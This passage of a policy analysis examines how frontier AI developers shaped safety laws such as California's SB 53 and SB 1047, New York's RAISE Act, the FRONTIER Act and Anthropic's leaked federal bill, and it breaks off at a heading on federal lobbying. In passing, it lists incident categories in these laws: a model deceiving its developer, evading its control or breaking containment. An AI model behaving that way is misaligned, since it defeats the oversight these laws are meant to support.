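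The promise to stop became weaker between the companies' commitments and the law. The Seoul signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, and a developer complies if it explains how it weighs its safeguards before release and then follows that explanation. If a developer's framework includes a promise to pause, the promise is binding only until the developer amends the framework, which it may do by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge in February 2026.

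California's SB 53 also does not require outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 1047, the stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included that requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

A company has a reason to write its policy more cautiously once the policy has legal consequences. Anthropic now has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In thezvi, Mowshowitz takes this as proof that developers will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". The two documents may instead serve different purposes, since a company can experiment more freely in a policy that no prosecutor will enforce. But a legislator who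 codifies a voluntary framework should not assume that its most ambitious parts will reappear in the legal version.

### Who signed the EU Code

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer had. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole Code and has to work out its own way to prove that it meets the same legal duties as the signatories.

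xAI's choice suggests that the similarity to existing practice made the safety chapter easier to accept. The company had promised in Seoul to write a framework, and the chapter largely asks for one. Its objections were to other parts of the Code, especially copyright, where the Commission was asking for something new. Meta had made the same promise in Seoul and still refused, so a familiar rule does not guarantee a company's agreement.

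### Why lawmakers start from existing practice

When a technology bill requires something the largest companies already do and have paid for, it is hard for opponents to make the common claims that nobody knows how to comply or that compliance will cost too much. Amodei used this point in June 2025 when he argued for a federal transparency standard. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety policies although no federal statute required it. A law also benefits the public because a company cannot drop the practice when competition becomes harder.

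Legislators in several states have reached similar conclusions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that a consensus is emerging around safety frameworks that companies must publish and implement. Its examples include the laws of California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Rules that go beyond current practice are harder to write. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress required audits now, auditors would have no agreed standard to apply.

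Existing practice can become a ceiling on regulation if lawmakers accept only what companies have shown to be feasible, because companies then set the limit through what they choose to try. Any further duty looks experimental, and its supporters have to prove that it can work before anyone has had a reason to attempt it. A bill can also turn the limit into law by pairing modest duties with a ban on stricter ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), comes close to this by combining transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations".

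So far, however, later bills have often added to earlier ones. Illinois included the third-party audits that California had left out. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, took up the Illinois requirement and would have greatly expanded it, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions of a large frontier developer, a frontier model and a catastrophic risk also largely matched those in recent state laws.

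On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the frontier safety part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the discussion draft and the bill. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident keeps wording from California's SB 53 but covers more. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The summary in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control without that condition, so one that hurts nobody could count. The summary also lists a model deceiving its developer in a way "demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk", which is almost word for word from SB 53. Anthropic used nearly the same sentence in its June framework.

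The FRONTIER Act would also let the government decide some of what a framework must contain. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and to write rules for licensing the independent organisations that verify developers' claims. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Existing practice is much less likely to become the most the law requires if a regulator can raise the minimum later, or if states remain free to do so.

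### Voluntary rules and the demand for law

A voluntary policy may also affect whether legislators act at all. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, *American Political Science Review*, 2019) examines whether companies can avoid strict public rules by adopting modest private ones. In survey experiments, the researchers told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this affected their support for government regulation.

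Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. The responses of activists and officials are important because they know more about regulation than voters do and have more influence over it.

Some of this probably applies to AI. Frontier developers are few, so one agreement can cover nearly all of them, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the largest effect under that condition. But voluntary environmental programmes usually address familiar, measurable harms such as pollution. Few people can judge whether a safety framework reduces the risk of a catastrophe, so the public may trust it too readily or ignore it. The experiments also measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, not what happened to a bill in a legislature, where lobbying, elections and news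 of accidents also have an influence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a real-world test of the same idea, because its signatories in September 2026 included all the main American frontier developers except Microsoft. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists a committee of the company's board alongside the internal controls and external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. If the experiments' findings hold, such a modest and widely supported agreement should reduce demand for legislation.

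There was little sign of this in the next two months. In October, Mother Jones reported that lawmakers of both parties were increasingly calling for regulation, with proposals for heavy taxes on AI companies, a pause in frontier development and a new cabinet-level department. One of the signatories was asking Congress for binding rules. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by thezvi.

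This does not refute Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked real organisations, and demand for a law might have risen even faster without it. Congress had little opportunity to act in any case, since it was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration already preferred voluntary pledges, so the accord did not need to change its position. The accord is more likely to affect undecided members of Congress, who can now point to outside auditors and board committees when they vote against a bill. Once Congress votes on a bill, the reasons these members give will be better evidence of the accord's effect than anything available so far.

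### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had already influenced legal text, and in the autumn of 2026 it began writing its own. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters (via CNA) that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June Advanced AI Framework.

Developers would have to test their frontier models, publish their findings and hire independent evaluators. To stop a dangerous model, the government would have to go through several steps:

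1. An evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, examines the developer and its models. If it finds an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, it has 72 hours from the end of its assessment to tell Commerce.
2. Commerce determines that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
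3. Commerce asks a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model's development, release or internal use.
4. The court makes up its own mind, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, in the words quoted by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It must also consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

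No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would lose most of their force. The FRONTIER Act would override the same laws, but Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

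The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them as a condition for stopping a model. A high threshold in a disclosure law means that companies publish less, but in a blocking power it means that the government must let a model run even if it expects dozens of deaths. The draft also narrowed California's test by changing "material" risk to "imminent" risk and by keeping only biological weapons from SB 53's list, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

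#### The objections

Many safety advocates thought the draft would leave the public less protected than it already was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called himself "viscerally angry" and made the most detailed case. Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi. State courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous. The draft would remove those powers for frontier models and give the federal government a replacement that is very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative to blocking the model could prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to weigh the harm done by an order, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of refusing one.

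Calvin's conclusion depends on whether a state court would use its powers against a frontier developer. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. On Calvin's reading, the draft would prevent states from enforcing such an order. Under current law, the states can at least bring their case, even if they lose it.

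Other critics concentrated on the evaluators, who could certify themselves and be paid by the developers they examined, provided that payment did not depend on the result. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic itself had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, and it proposed exploring a licensing system. The October draft included none of these safeguards. Even proposals that rely on competition between private overseers usually give government a larger role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers certified by private bodies receive protection from some lawsuits,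 but government would authorise and supervise those bodies.

The draft was also hard to update. Hashim writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Congress took years to produce a serious bill, while Anthropic expects models to change within months. Existing practice is therefore more likely to become a ceiling under this draft than under the FRONTIER Act, which also overrides state laws but lets a federal regulator raise the requirements.

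Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued in remarks that thezvi quotes that the draft should not have included any preemption under the test Anthropic had set in June. He said the draft was weaker than the June framework, and in places weaker than existing state law. He also asked how anyone could have watched the summer's incidents and still think the June proposals were sufficient. Wiener, who in February had recommended SB 53 as a national standard, said the draft did not do enough for public safety.

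Mother Jones criticised the draft for omitting harms such as AI-powered fraud and for concentrating power in one agency of an administration friendly to the industry. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said by contrast that the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could reach much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework's computing threshold was a tenth of California's, but it also set minimum levels of revenue or research spending. If the draft kept those financial tests, few start-ups would be covered.

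Bullock was also the draft's most careful defender. He called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He preferred some of its provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, including those on employing auditors continuously and giving them access to information. He also saw a reason to limit emergency powers and rulemaking, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA recounts.

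Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI, agreed about the motive but was less sympathetic. She concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of an executive able to stop it at will than its public warnings suggest. Fear of political abuse can explain why a court should review a shutdown, but it does not explain the self-certified evaluators or why states should lose their powers as well.

#### Anthropic's reply

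Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on October 18 in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft, which Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices, put part of it into legal text. He said some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were not ready for legal language.

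Cimino conceded most on preemption. According to Stanciuc, he said that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He added that the company had included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation elsewhere.

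He defended using the courts to block a model and compared this to the way officials deal with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He added that the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the clause forbidding any other agency to suspend a model, unless those powers would stop a model by some other means. He was willing to reconsider the risk thresholds, which he said Anthropic had taken directly from California law, and promised proposals on evaluators.

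He also pointed to two changes that Anthropic had made since the summer. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement, but he rejected the comparison with chemical hazards because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

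Cimino's explanation of the draft as a translation is only partly convincing. The June framework included a court route among its options, so Anthropic could fairly choose it. But the framework allowed action on a missing risk report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, whereas the draft required an imminent catastrophe and a separate case from Commerce. Anthropic also asked for preemption in return for less than the framework had demanded. As an opening offer, the draft started from a position the company had publicly described as too weak.

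#### What changed in November

Amodei's five principles of November 30 differ from the draft on nearly every point the critics had raised.

| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Preemption only in return for a very strong federal regime | Overrides state frontier laws and bars states from suspending models | A federal floor, with states free to go further "in most areas" |
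| Blocking a model | Several options, by agency or court | Commerce must convince a court of an imminent catastrophe | Regulators can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Evaluators | Published standards, possible licensing | Registration and self-certification | Government testers or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| Pace of development | No limit | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next |

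The biggest change is that states could adopt stricter rules for frontier models without waiting for Congress. Amodei kept to Anthropic's earlier position on liability, and Cimino had said the draft left state common law on liability in place.

The critics probably had some effect, since Cimino promised changes on several of these points within two days of the leak. The pacing proposals have a different origin, because Amodei was already arguing for slower frontier development in September, before the draft became public. Stating a principle is also easier than negotiating a bill. The words "in most areas" leave room for some preemption, and some members of Congress still want it. Anthropic already had a strict public test for preemption in June but still circulated the October draft.

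## What a developer's support or opposition does to a bill

Developers seldom write a whole bill, though Anthropic did in 2026. More often a legislator writes one, and the companies ask for changes, endorse it or try to stop it. Their letters show fairly well what they wanted, but it is harder to tell how often their requests were the reason they got it.

### When one company breaks ranks

A legislator who proposes a new duty for AI developers often cannot judge whether developers could carry it out. If every developer calls the duty unworkable, the legislator may have to drop it. But if one large developer says it could comply, lobbyists can no longer tell a committee that the whole industry finds the duty impossible. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic told California's governor that SB 1047 "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

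A developer that supports a bill and says it can easily comply answers only the objection that compliance is too difficult. Opponents can still argue that the rule is a matter for Congress or that it will help China. They also have an easier task, because they can block the bill by winning over a committee, either chamber or the governor, while supporters need all of them.

In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard examined why a company would support a climate policy that costs it money. In 2004 Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a state standard for renewable energy. Xcel then found that the standard cost its competitors' older gas plants far more than it cost Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

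Kennard's basic model has two firms that sell the same product. Regulation of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F measures how well prepared the firm is. Firm 1's profit is then

π₁ = (α + rγ₁)² / 9, where γ₁ = 1/F₂ − 2/F₁

and α reflects the size of the market. Stricter regulation increases firm 1's profit only if γ₁ is positive, which means that firm 1 must be more than twice as well prepared as firm 2. Regulation raises firm 1's costs, but it raises firm 2's costs by more, so firm 1 gains market share. Suppose that α is 10 and firm 2's preparedness is 1. Firm 1 earns 11.1 without regulation. With regulation of strictness 1, it earns 11.9 if its preparedness is 3, but only 10.4 if its preparedness is 1.5. A small head start is not enough to make the rule profitable.

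To test the idea, Kennard examined 8,216 listed American firms during the campaign for a 2009 climate bill that would have capped carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Firms were more likely to be supporters if a larger share of their competitors were in places that relied heavily on coal power. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the probability of support was around 70% higher, relative to the base rate. Kennard warns that this is only a correlation. Corporate support was also not enough to make the bill law. It closely followed a draft by a coalition that included BP and Duke Energy, and it passed the House but was never enacted.

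Kennard's theory explains why firms take sides better than why legislators listen to them. In her model, firms influence the policymaker through campaign contributions, whereas a developer that disagrees with the rest of its industry mainly provides information, which may be correct even if the developer has a selfish motive. The theory also doesn't fully explain AI developers' positions. Anthropic had a safety policy of the kind SB 1047 required, which would have made compliance cheaper, but so did OpenAI and Google, and neither supported the bill.

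### How to tell influence from coincidence

A change that follows a company's request may have happened anyway. Four questions help to separate the two:

- Did the company make the request before lawmakers made the change?
- Does the new text match the request in details that other groups had not asked for?
- Whom do the lawmakers credit, and what reasons do they give?
- Who else wanted the same thing, and could they have got it without the company?

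None of this evidence is conclusive. A company may request a change it knows lawmakers already plan to make. A legislator may credit a company to win its endorsement, or hide its role to avoid embarrassment. Private lobbying leaves few documents, so the lack of a letter does not prove a lack of influence. Influence over a bill's wording is also different from influence over its passage, since a company can get a bill rewritten that then fails.

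### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high risk. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials that they were worried about general-purpose systems falling into this class. That September the company sent officials a seven-page White Paper, which Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. As Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported, OpenAI made these requests, among others:

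- Lawmakers should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high risk by default. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording to that effect. It created a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties.
- They should scrap an amendment that would have made a system high risk if its output could pass for authentic human work. The Parliament's text did not include it.
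- They should exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. Lawmakers later added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions.

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He also complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but objected when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

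The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the Act, and the text closely matches its requests. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had also considered excluding such systems in November 2021, before the White Paper. ChatGPT's release a year later led the Parliament to rethink its approach to such models. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had since "evolved substantially".

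No official in Perrigo's account credits OpenAI with a change. The company probably helped to defeat the high-risk classification, but there is no good way to separate its influence from Microsoft's and Google's. It more plausibly influenced the exemption for minor tasks, where it gave specific examples. The Parliament's text was a negotiating position, but the Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept separate rules for general-purpose models and an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions.

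### SB 1047 and its amendments

California's SB 1047 is a much better test, because Anthropic published an itemised list of requests and the legislature responded within weeks. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. A State Assembly committee analysis described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Their developers would have to follow a safety and security protocol, and the state could sue them for violations before any harm had occurred.

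Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers adopted all its amendments. It wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but could decide what it contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. To show how immature the field was, Anthropic admitted that applying its own policy for the first time had "uncovered many ambiguities".

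The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarizes the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The table lists Anthropic's main requests beside those changes.

| Anthropic's request | What lawmakers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End most penalties where no harm has occurred | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but kept court orders | Mostly accepted |
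| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Added it as a factor | Accepted |
| Publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with a new agency | Required publication, with copies to the Attorney General | Mostly accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed the perjury penalty | Accepted |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for AI and computing power | Removed them | Accepted |
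| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its most important duties to an existing agency | Partly accepted |
| Stop treating deletion of a model as a remedy | Removed explicit mention of deletion and full shutdown | Mostly accepted |
| Limit whistleblower protection to matters concerning the safety plan | Eased some duties concerning contractors | Mostly refused |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them | Refused |
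| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Kept the short deadline | Refused |

In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". In places, lawmakers had moved away from Anthropic's position. The Frontier Model Division would have issued optional guidance for auditors, while the amended bill called for binding rules. The board overseeing the system grew from five members to nine.

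The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is the bill's passage on reasonable care. Anthropic had proposed that the quality of a company's safety plan should affect whether the company is judged to have taken reasonable care, and three weeks later the bill included this. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* also attributes the limit on lawsuits before a catastrophe to Anthropic. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

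Some of the matches between Anthropic's requests and the amendments are weaker evidence of its influence because others wanted similar changes. Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rules to feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and describes a new $10 million threshold for developers who adapt existing models as protection for open-source work. Anthropic had asked for a similar threshold, as had others. Its influence on the enforcement provisions is well supported, and it plausibly shared influence over the rest of the package. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, said the changes loosened legal liability.

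Wiener made about half of the changes Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic still did not endorse the bill. It told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", added that it was not certain of this, and did not ask him to sign.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The amendments did not win over the bill's main opponents. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it supported the intent behind parts of the bill, but that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they matter to competitiveness and national security. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill only asked laboratories to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint.

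The bill also had opponents outside the AI companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and urged a veto. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on August 19 that the amendments had improved the bill, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design. KQED reported that several Democrats in California's congressional delegation had asked Newsom for a veto and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill. The Assembly still passed it, 49 to 15.

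Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become equally dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

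OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom did not adopt its argument. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also rejected the bill without claiming that developers would be unable to comply, a claim he did not need and that Anthropic's letter may have made harder to use.

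His stated reasons may not have been his only ones. He began the veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and KQED reported that the state had signed an agreement with Nvidia the month before. A year later he signed a law that also singled out the largest developers, so that focus alone cannot have been a decisive objection, though he may have minded it less when the duties were lighter. So many companies, trade groups and members of his own party asked for a veto that nobody can show OpenAI's letter changed the outcome.

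### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the provision. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times on June 5, calling a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too quickly for anyone to know what rules it would need. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

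The Senate softened the provision without following his suggestion. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, made the ban a condition for receiving certain federal money. At the end of June he agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and voices. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike the provision, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

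Her reasons differed from Amodei's. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and privacy, and Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. These officials had formal powers to defend and more influence with Republican senators than the head of an AI company did.

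Amodei contradicted the idea that all leading developers needed the moratorium, which may have given its opponents a useful quotation, but there is no comparable sign that he changed a vote. The vote margin also exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed.

### SB 53 as a second attempt

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert group to advise California on frontier AI. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then expanded his new bill, SB 53, to reflect these recommendations. The bill left out SB 1047's liability rules, and amendments in early September removed a requirement for outside audits.

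On September 8, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, KQED reported. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. He said it struck a balance between protecting communities and allowing the AI industry to thrive, and his office presented it as building on the expert report. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, suggests that the industry influenced the bill at least as much as the report did.

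SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, which makes it much like the bill Anthropic described in July 2024. But it lacks the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The experts' recommendations and Wiener's need for a bill that Newsom would sign each explain much of the remaining resemblance just as well as Anthropic's proposal does.

Anthropic's influence on SB 53's reporting deadline is easy to overstate. In a 2024 letter, the company asked for 15 days and did not get it, and SB 53 later adopted 15 days for most incidents. But the EU's AI Act had already set a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so California had another model to copy.

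In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to avoid duplication between California's rules and those of similar democratic governments, noting that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice and had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations. The final law allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but a company cannot satisfy California's requirements just by signing the EU Code. OpenAI did not endorse the bill before it passed. Afterwards it said it was "pleased" with the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

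Anthropic's endorsement came in the last week of the legislative session, too late to have shaped most of the text. It may have helped with the final votes and with Newsom, but Newsom had objected to the earlier bill mainly because of its design, which Wiener had already changed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. Anthropic did not yet support the New York bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that the bill seemed too broad and might burden smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, disputed this.

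Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December. According to press reports, she first proposed replacing much of the text with California's. The final agreement cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark while the federal government lagged. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

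Technology companies and investors had lobbied for a weaker law, and they got one. But after California passed SB 53, Hochul had her own reason to seek similar rules in New York. President Trump had also just signed an executive order against state AI laws, which made a law unlike any other state's riskier to defend. The changes resemble SB 53 more than they resemble any one company's demands, so companies probably influenced New York's law more through SB 53 than through direct requests to the state.

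The RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic had wanted to extend the same deadline to 15 days in California in 2024, but it supported the RAISE Act anyway. A legislator who treats every objection in a company's letter as a condition for its support may therefore concede more than necessary.

### The 2026 laws in Illinois and California

In 2024 Anthropic worried that badly designed audits would distract from the most important safety questions, but it later supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits. Its support weakened the argument that no developer could accept them. Wiener had already included audits in California's SB 1047, against the wishes of much of the industry, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that it put them into the Illinois law.

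OpenAI publicly endorsed two California laws, SB 813 on independent safety assessment and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors, on September 9, 2026, when the legislature could no longer change their text. The regular session had ended on August 31. Both laws began as bills in early 2025. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the idea behind SB 813, which originally offered developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body certified them.

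Lehane's endorsement could still have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bills, since he no longer had to fear a public fight over them with one of the state's largest AI companies. OpenAI may also have asked for changes privately before September. But the public endorsement cannot explain what the laws contain or why the legislature passed them.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Company's position | Evidence that it had influence | What else could explain the outcome |
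|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI wanted general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class | Moderate: close match, many allies | Microsoft, Google, earlier Council proposals, ChatGPT's release |
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024 | Anthropic offered support for changes | Strong on enforcement, weaker elsewhere | Start-ups, open-source developers, members of Congress |
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | OpenAI opposed, Anthropic cautiously favourable | Weak for OpenAI: Newsom rejected its main argument | Leading Democrats, trade groups, Newsom's own views |
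| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Amodei opposed | Weak | Attorneys general, governors, Blackburn's concerns |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed | Moderate on design, weak on passage | Expert report, lessons of the veto |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Industry sought a weaker law | Moderate for the industry, weak for any one company | California's law, pressure from the White House |
| SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic supported | Weak on the text | Earlier state laws and audit proposals |
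| SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | OpenAI endorsed after the session | None on the text from the endorsement | Fathom and the legislators who wrote the bills |

The evidence of influence is strongest for detailed requests about wording. Anthropic's 2024 letter asked Wiener for specific changes to SB 1047, and he could accept some of them without giving up the bill. The effect of a general statement for or against a bill is harder to show, because many others also take positions and the decision usually has several causes. Only the SB 1047 amendments pass the first three of the four tests. They fail the fourth, and the bill never became law.

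Politicians sometimes claim that developers have far more influence. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Gizmodo found little evidence for this, and Colorado's law on AI discrimination and hundreds of other state AI bills came before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

The fate of the bills Anthropic supported is weak evidence that its support helps bills pass. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all became law with its support, while SB 1047, which it never fully endorsed, did not. But companies tend to endorse bills after legislators have removed what they disliked most, and those bills have fewer opponents anyway. A fairer test would be a bill that one frontier developer supported without reservation while the others fought it to the end, and none of these bills fits that description.

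## Lobbying and election spending

Endorsing a bill costs a company almost nothing. Developers also pay lobbyists to argue for their positions in Washington year-round, and some companies and executives spend far more on electing lawmakers who agree with them. American law requires public reports on both kinds of spending, so the amounts are easier to find out than the results.

### Federal lobbying

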